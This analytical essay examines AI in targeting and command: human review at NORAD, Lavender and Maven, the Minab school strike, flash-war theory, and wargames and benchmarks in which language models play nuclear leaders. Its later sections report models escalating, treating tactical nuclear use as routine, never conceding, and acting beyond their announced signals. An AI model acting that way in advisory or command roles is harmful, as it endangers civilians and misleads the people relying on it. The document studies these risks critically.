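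Human approval worked much better at NORAD in 1979, because officers could check their screens against the sensors. A reviewer who sees only what the software has selected cannot make that kind of check. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, warns that AI can determine which options reach a commander, and approving one of those options does not bring back the ones that were left out.

Another reason to require approval is that someone must answer for each attack. Davidovic replies that a commander who describes which targets to attack within an area can be as responsible as one who picks a single target, if their information is equally good. Often it won't be, since civilians may enter the area after the commander has defined it. An officer who approves each strike can look again, if the display is up to date and there is time.

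### A standard for advice

Amoroso and colleagues want a separate standard of human control for decision-support systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed limiting how long, where and on what scale autonomous weapons may operate, and requiring that a person be able to step in or switch them off. Such rules do little about software that only gives advice, because a person already controls the weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has the same gap.

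Under the proposed standard, the people using such software must be able to:

- check whether what it reports is true
- form a considered judgment of its recommendations
- assess the likely effects of acting on them
- filter out information and advice they do not accept

Amoroso and colleagues argue that a person without the time and means to do this provides only a "façade of control". They want displays that slow people down before grave decisions, a clear division of responsibility from design to use, and training that teaches operators to doubt the software. They would put these requirements in a treaty or, failing that, in national military manuals.

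They apply the same reasoning to the hope, which Horowitz shares, that faster nuclear warning would give leaders more time to think. They reply that leaders would have to spend some or all of that time checking the software. How much time this would take depends largely on whether leaders have another source to check it against.

The proposal sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. An officer with eight seconds to stop a missile could not meet its requirements, so any real control would have to come earlier, when the captain chose the settings. For slower decisions, a military could test compliance by adding known errors to the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers caught. In the example above, the careful officer would catch 10 of 20 errors and the hurried officer would catch 2.

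## What have the wars of the 2020s handed to AI?

In the wars of the 2020s, armed forces have mostly used AI to find targets and guide weapons to them, while people have kept the formal power to approve attacks. The three wars in the table differ in how meaningful that approval was.

| War | What the AI does | What people decide | Main pressure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and Russia, from 2022 | Steers drones in the last stretch of an attack, marks vehicles in video | Which target to attack, in nearly all known cases | Jamming | Captured drones, claims by makers and ministries |
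| Gaza, from 2023 | Scores people as suspected militants, proposes buildings to bomb | The cut-off score, how many civilian deaths to accept, each strike | Commanders' demand for more targets | Unnamed Israeli officers, whom the military contradicts |
| United States and Iran, from 2026 | Combines intelligence and proposes targets | The target lists and each strike | Large amounts of data and a policy of speed | Leaks from an unreleased review, officials' statements |

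### Drones that finish the attack

A small attack drone usually needs a pilot who watches its video and steers by radio. The signal weakens as the drone drops behind trees or buildings, and a jammer beside the target may cut it in the last few hundred metres. By 2025 both Ukraine and Russia had put small computers on some of their drones to cope with losing the signal. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The computer then locates the marked patch in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link fails, the drone carries on towards the vehicle.

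American policy would class such a drone as semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the target. But the computer only follows a pattern in the image, so if smoke hides the vehicle or another vehicle crosses in front of it, the drone may lock on to the wrong object when the pilot can no longer stop it.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit needs six or seven drones for each hit at 15%, and one or two at 75%. Bondar relied largely on Ukrainian officials and developers, who have an interest in good results. Even half the improvement would cut the number needed to a little over two, which would help explain why units want the computers.

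A few drones may also choose their own targets. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a captured Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Its parts included a computer powerful enough for the task. This is decent evidence that the drone could choose targets, but weaker evidence that Russian units let it do so, because a destroyed truck looks the same whether a pilot or the drone chose it. Both armies fly large numbers of drones on fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control until impact.

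### Delta and Svod

Ukrainian volunteers began work on Delta, the country's main command software, years before the 2022 invasion. It puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on a shared map. Avengers, an AI tool connected to Delta, marks vehicles in drone video. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that Avengers detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, though this may count the same tank more than once if it appears in several videos. Commanders still choose what to attack from the targets shown on the map.

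Russia's defence ministry has been developing a system called Svod, which Russian officials say will combine satellite images, aerial photographs and other intelligence, and use AI to model how a battle might develop and suggest options. That would bring it closer to command than Delta's map is. So far, the evidence for these abilities is mostly officials' promises. Russian military bloggers often accuse commanders of reporting advances that never happened. If Svod relied on those reports, it would base its suggestions on incorrect troop positions.

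### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military adopted AI in Gaza because it wanted more targets than its analysts could find. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. The system, called the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures for an analyst to review. In November 2023 the military wrote on its website that the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification. An analyst who approved every recommendation would meet that goal whether or not the machine was accurate.

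Lavender proposes people as targets. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, described it in April 2024 from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, engineers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar features, such as membership of a messaging group with a known militant, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Commanders chose the score above which someone counted as a suspect. Lowering it made the list of suspects longer and less accurate. At one point the list held 37,000 names.

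Staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found the software right about 90% of the time. The officers said that after that they could treat its output almost as an order. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each name, a rate at which one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The officer mainly confirmed that the name belonged to a man, since the armed groups' fighters are men. This check could reveal an error if the software had flagged a woman using a militant's old phone, but not if it had flagged a policeman, a rescue worker or a man with the same name as a militant. If the account is accurate, the military had in effect delegated the decision about who was a militant to the software, because the reviewer would have approved almost any man it wrongly flagged.

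Commanders made other decisions that mattered at least as much and did not depend on Lavender's accuracy. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that the air force often bombed suspects at home with their families.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The first denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that starts from known militants and finds people who resemble them. He also said that people make the decisions. The 20-second figure is harder to confirm. It comes from an unnamed officer's memory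 and applies to junior suspects early in the war, and other staff worked on a strike after Lavender had produced a name. The Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiment trusted software less than they trusted human colleagues, but nobody had told them to accept its list.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took its place, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Palantir's software shows drone video, radar, satellite data and text on one screen. Typically, the software marks a possible target and displays the stored intelligence about it. Staff then review the entry and match a weapon to the target, and a commander approves the strike.

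Anthropic's language model Claude works alongside Maven. According to The New York Times (2026), it helps to identify points of interest but doesn't create targets directly. It had this role while the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over the model's military uses.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports for Newsweek that their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools let American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

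The Pentagon has not said how much of this work AI did, but exercises before the war give some idea. Emelia Probasco, who also worked on the comparison of Aegis and Patriot, reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the output of the more than 2,000 targeting staff who worked on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But this compares an exercise with a war, and it measures how many targets the staff processed rather than how many they got right.

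Maven was a response to the volume of data, but the rush to use it in Iran was largely a choice. American planners chose when the war would start, and many of their targets were buildings, which don't move. Amoroso and colleagues would count this as time pressure that commanders created.

### How long did anyone look at each target?

The published figures give a review time for Gaza but not for Iran.

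| Case | Published figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, early in the war | One officer's estimate | 20 seconds of review per name |
| Iran, first day | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | One target struck every 86 seconds |
| Iran, first month | 13,000 targets in 30 days | One target struck every 3 minutes 19 seconds |
| 18th Airborne Corps, a goal for exercises | 1,000 decisions an hour by about 20 people | 72 seconds of one person's time per decision |

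The figures for Iran, such as one strike every 86 seconds, are intervals between strikes, so they don't show whether staff checked targets carefully or barely at all. If 20 people on duty at any time had shared the first day's targets equally, one person could have spent about 29 minutes on each target. With 100 people, it would have been almost two and a half hours. Staff had also chosen targets for the opening strikes beforehand and could have reviewed them weeks or years earlier.

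Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence. He knows the subject well, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement. doc.surf's *2026 Minab school attack*, an online encyclopedia article, states that Maven can produce 1,000 target packages an hour. This is close enough to the 18th Airborne Corps's goal that someone may have reported the goal as a capability. Even if the figure is right, it measures how fast the software proposes targets, and commanders can take as long as they like to decide on each proposal.

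### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to a UN fact-finding mission's report (summarised in Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). Iranian state media gave higher figures.

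The Pentagon has not released its investigation. In September 2026 Bloomberg published an account of it based on officials who knew the findings. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, lists the failures that Bloomberg reported: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, shortened timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Together with earlier reporting, this gives the following sequence:

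1. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed walls and separate entrances dividing the two, and a playground. Some analysts noticed, but the main targeting database still listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.
2. One analyst questioned the entry as early as 2019, according to reports that Senator Tim Kaine cited in a letter to Pete Hegseth. Officials nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a military target, Kaine (2026) wrote.
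3. Maven recommended the site, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays from Bloomberg.
4. The software in which staff prepare targets contained alerts that old intelligence needed checking again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", as Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports.
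5. The school decided to close at about 10 a.m., soon after the first attacks on the country. A missile struck between 10:23 and 10:45, before many parents could get there.

The record was probably out of date because analysts had had little reason to keep it current. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had historically given Iran's navy less attention. President Trump then made the navy a top priority of the war, so planners turned to the agency's naval data. CNN's sources said the military believed the school was a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards.

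Bloomberg's sources also blamed staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the investigation, refers to a "gutted" civilian-protection office. Such an office employs people to check what stands near a target and who uses it. A larger staff would plausibly have noticed a playground, but somebody had already caught the error in 2019 and could not get the entry changed, so more staff would have helped only if someone had acted on what they found.

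Much of this depends on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agencies. The outdated record is the best-supported part. The Washington Post (2026) and The New York Times both reported it within two weeks, and CNN and Bloomberg later found the same. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which fits a wrong entry on a list much better than a stray missile. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

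Official secrecy has made the rest harder to settle. An American official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. According to Cohen, commanders had still not ordered the third stage by early July, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An American official told CNN that the separate investigation had replaced this stage. An officer from outside Central Command submitted that investigation's report in April, and Central Command kept it. When asked whether he would release it, Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

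### How far was AI to blame?

The text of Erfan's newsletter lists reliance on AI as one of four causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and the staffing cuts, though in its title the Pentagon blames AI. By contrast, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. Petraeus is probably right, but we still don't know from this how much the decision relied on Maven.

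The evidence suggests that the incorrect record and the decision to skip the checks did more to cause the strike than Maven did. If the record had been correct, nothing in it would have led Maven to recommend the school. Without Maven, the building would still have been on file as a military site, so planners working by hand might well have chosen it too. If commanders had obeyed the warnings, someone would have had to look at the site again, and recent satellite images showed a playground.

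AI most likely contributed by making the pace possible. A staff that could prepare only 50 targets for the first day would have had more time for each one, and might have left out a minor naval building. Maven's recommendation may also have made an old database entry look newly confirmed, when the software had only read the same database. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing procedures "can speed up that type of error".

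The commanders who approved the Minab strike accepted the classification of the site that their computers displayed but disregarded the alert that this classification was old, so they did not simply trust a machine too much. On the *Vincennes*, an officer under attack did not check the correct altitude, which was on a console. The Minab commanders had far more time to act on their warning. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is limited because nobody gets a last chance to look once a drone has lost its link, whereas people had several chances to look at Minab.

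### More AI as the remedy

Central Command responded to Minab partly by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also made changes that do not depend on AI, adding more publicly available information about civilian activity and strengthening the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

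Software suits part of this job. No staff could compare new satellite images of thousands of sites with old ones every week, but a program could, and it might have detected the walls and the playground. A second program that used the same old database would repeat the mistake, so the check would need to draw on new images and public information. These would give analysts an independent source, as the radars and satellites did for NORAD's officers in 1979.

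Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a flagged entry stays wrong until a person changes it. Warnings may also not be enough, since the commanders at Minab reportedly had some already. If the new software caught nine in ten outdated entries but hurried commanders overrode two-thirds of its alerts, it would stop only three in ten strikes on such entries. If they overrode none, it would stop nine in ten. Under these assumptions, a rule that makes commanders answer the alerts would do more good than a better detector.

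### Somalia before and after Maven

The US military was using Maven long before the war with Iran. Citing a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi reports that the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

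| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and about 19 reflect deadlier ones. The rise in the last row, from one in seven strikes (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), suggests a real worsening, but the numbers are small. A gap of that size would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

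Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike with or without AI. The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so nobody outside it can compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

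The Intercept published the same analysis under a stronger headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi 2026). The headline is true, but readers may infer that AI caused the rise, which the data cannot establish. Shabibi concludes more carefully that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data cannot rule out a real improvement either, since looser rules could have hidden it.

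One incident suggests how better detection can lead to more harm. In October 2019, during the American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and that might otherwise have driven past. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If the men were civilians, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the mistake about who was inside came from people or procedures.

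People who expect AI to spare civilians are usually thinking of other uses, such as finding schools near a target or choosing a smaller weapon. Lewis thinks such tools are possible but says militaries rarely ask for them. He also argues that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its strikes cannot know whether its tools make things better or worse for civilians. If he is right, the missing third stage of the Minab assessment has consequences beyond that one school.

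### Command, or the work that feeds it?

In all three wars, AI has mainly taken over work that informs command decisions: watching video, searching records, scoring people and drawing up lists. Political leaders decided to fight, and commanders chose the campaigns and how much civilian harm they would accept. If the V2U works as Ukraine describes, it makes a full command decision, but only about what one drone attacks.

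Lavender is the strongest evidence that the boundary can fail. Deciding who counts as an enemy fighter is a commander's responsibility, and a 20-second check of a person's sex leaves most of that decision to the software. At Minab, by contrast, senior people knew that the information might be old and chose to go ahead. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both cases support their warning, though for different reasons.

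The size of the campaign also affects how much anyone can check. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes in a day limits the time reviewers can spend on each target, unless the staff is very large or did the work beforehand. A human gives that order, but software makes it possible by supplying enough targets. Feldstein thinks American leaders came to confuse the speed and scale of strikes with military success. In July, according to Axios, Cooper told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

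## What happens in simulations when machines command?

In simulations, language models that play national leaders often escalate and readily threaten to use nuclear weapons. Their choices also vary with the model, the wording of the question, and even when the same question is run again. Simulations are the main evidence because people still make the command decisions in today's wars, and no two automated command systems are known to have fought each other. The best-known warning about such a war is based on an analogy with a stock-market crash.

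### Flash war

A flash war is a conflict that escalates because two sides' automated systems react to each other too quickly for people to stop them. It can happen even if every system works as its owners intended. One country might program its patrol drones to approach any foreign radar that locks on to them, while its neighbour programs its radars to lock on to any drone that approaches. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but together they could bring the drones within firing range before either government knew there was a dispute. In the two-state model of delegation, this is the extra harm *e*, and people who fear flash war think *e* is large.

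The model for this fear is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the company's program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

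MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), an edited summary of the same report, explains how a loop formed. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and soon tried to sell them. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. When the high-frequency traders found too few other buyers, they sold to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price of the contract fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. Then the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

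Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. A person had started it by choosing a poor setting on a day when traders were nervous. The fund's program sold its 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and had taken more than five hours to trade the first 75,000 contracts.

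### Why markets can stop and armies can't

The exchange could stop the fall because every order for the contract passed through its computers, so it did not have to find out who was selling or get anyone's agreement. After the market closed, exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. In June 2010 regulators approved a wider safeguard, a five-minute halt in any covered share whose price moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

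Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such safeguards. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and a side that is winning has little reason to want a pause.

States could instead build automatic stops into their own systems, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes. But during the crash, many trading firms' programs paused automatically when prices fell sharply, and some firms then left the market altogether. With so many buyers gone at once, some shares lost nearly all their value for a few minutes. The exchange's pause worked better because it stopped everyone at the same moment. Similarly, a country whose defences stopped while its enemy's kept going could be worse off than if it had no automatic stop.

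Defense One (2015) suggests using a person as a "human circuit breaker" and gives Stanislav Petrov's judgment in 1983 as the example. Petrov had minutes to think, but in the worst 15 seconds of the flash crash the price fell 1.7%, and a person could hardly have understood what was happening in that time.

The crash is good evidence that programs can jointly produce a result none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence about armies, because traders can exchange the same contract thousands of times in a few seconds, whereas a missile must fly to its target and a battery eventually runs out of missiles. Cyberattacks resemble the crash more closely. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, expects defenders against cyber and electronic attacks to leave humans out of the decision process because any human delay would be critical.

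### A wargame with automated forces

In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the results of a wargame set in a future East Asia where every side had AI and autonomous weapons. China was the dominant power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast.

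The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a move-by-move account:

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system, but the carrier was too old-fashioned for this to matter much.
2. American and Japanese warships exercised near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
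3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
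6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if play had continued.

RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The foundation puts more weight on misunderstanding. The American side could not interpret a blockade by one ship, and China may have seen attacks on uncrewed vessels and aircraft as low-risk because nobody would die. The American and Japanese side relied mainly on human decisions, so it was probably people who chose to sink the submarine.

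Players in the game also signalled resolve by changing how autonomous their weapons were, as the fleet did near the Senkakus. RAND thinks that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

RAND concluded that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, because losing a drone gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. In the simulation, the American and Japanese side mostly worked this way. The Chinese side let machines make the decisions and used crewed ships, which gave it control over when the conflict escalated. A government that read only this last result might conclude that restraint had lost the allies the initiative.

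This was one exploratory game, played when neither China nor the United States had large forces of this kind, so the machines' behaviour in it was based on people's assumptions in 2020.

### The first language models in command

Language models made it possible to test a machine's choices directly, but they also introduce a danger other than speed. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists the fear, raised by others, that defence planners will rely on brittle recommendations from software they cannot inspect.

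Two studies from 2024 are still widely cited, though their models, of roughly the GPT-4 generation, are now several generations old. Rivera and colleagues let models run invented nations that could trade, negotiate, arm or attack. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same crisis, in which an American carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan and the United States had a new AI-enabled weapon. The models' answers overlapped considerably with the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

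A third exercise from that year suggests the opposite. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), one team led by people and another led by AI each played the American National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis. The human team declined to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, two small island groups held by Taiwan. But it escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war, and China backed down. The AI team was more cautious, and China invaded Taiwan.

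The games show that counting aggressive moves is a poor way to measure danger, because a move that looks restrained can also encourage an opponent. Each team played only one game, so the results cannot establish that caution caused the invasion.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed test of language models as opposing leaders. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

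The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks. The crises included a test of an alliance, competition for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The model picked its action from 30 descriptions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each description a number from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the numbers to the models.

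The game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one. The program notified only the side that had made the move, so the rival had to guess whether the action it saw was deliberate. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

The table shows the results. Each model took 14 seats, including both sides of its game against itself, but the win totals include only games against other models.

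| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

### What a deadline changed

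Nine games had no stated deadline and could run for 40 turns. In the other 12, the models were told when the crisis would end. With a deadline, Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33% and GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 75%.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and acted accordingly. Its rivals came to exploit this, and it lost slowly. In its game against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. With a deadline, waiting meant certain defeat, and GPT-5.2 escalated near the end against opponents that had come to expect restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead at turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

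Claude behaved much the same under both conditions. At low stakes its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once a crisis became serious it usually did more than it had announced. When it played against itself, it used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7.

These are small numbers. If deadlines made no difference and each game were independent, chance alone would produce a swing as large as Claude's about 6% of the time. The same is true of GPT-5.2's swing, but the two results are not separate evidence because the models played each other. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as one where a leader's regime is about to fall, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story.

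The pattern still matters for testing, because real nuclear warnings also come with a deadline. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have judged it almost too passive.

### How often did the models use nuclear weapons?

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. The 95% figure probably overstates how often a model decided to fire. It counts every action numbered 450 or higher as use, but at least two of those actions, a strategic nuclear threat (850) and a final nuclear warning (950), are only threats. Claude justified one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". The counts also appear to include actions that the accident rule had made more aggressive.

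Models reached all-out war three times, twice by accident. In one game GPT-5.2 chose the final warning, and in another it chose a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned both choices into all-out nuclear war. Payne describes the escalations to all-out war as GPT-5.2's choices in some footnotes, but states in the main text that they were not. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in a scenario about fear of a first strike.

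Even with these corrections, the models treated tactical nuclear weapons as an ordinary tool of pressure. They placed the boundary between limited nuclear use and total war, whereas governments have kept to a stricter one since 1945 by not using nuclear weapons in war at all.

Nuclear threats seldom worked in the games. After 268 actions at the nuclear level, the rival de-escalated only 25% of the time.

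In about 650 choices, the models never made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times. A losing model might fight less hard for a turn, but it did not withdraw or offer the other side anything. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for models to learn than surrender, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

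### A benchmark of nuclear decisions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler approach and far more data. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios. Half concern how far to escalate in a crisis, and the rest deal with arms control, whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and how to stop another country from acquiring them. The team turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which real country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

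In the escalation questions, a model recommended one of five actions: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The questions have no answer key, so the scores measure which actions models tend to choose rather than how often they are right.

The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers, and Claude never recommended it.

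The models were less consistent than these averages suggest. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question, and how often its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | Same answer five times | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
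| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

An officer who asked DeepSeek one of these questions and got a nuclear threat in reply might well have got a milder answer by asking again. Gemini was the most consistent model but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9%.

The rate of nuclear threats and use depended more on which country had to decide than on added pressure. Averaged across the models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Some differences between countries may be sensible. Pakistan,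 for example, openly relies on the threat of early nuclear use, and identical advice to every government would not reflect that policy.

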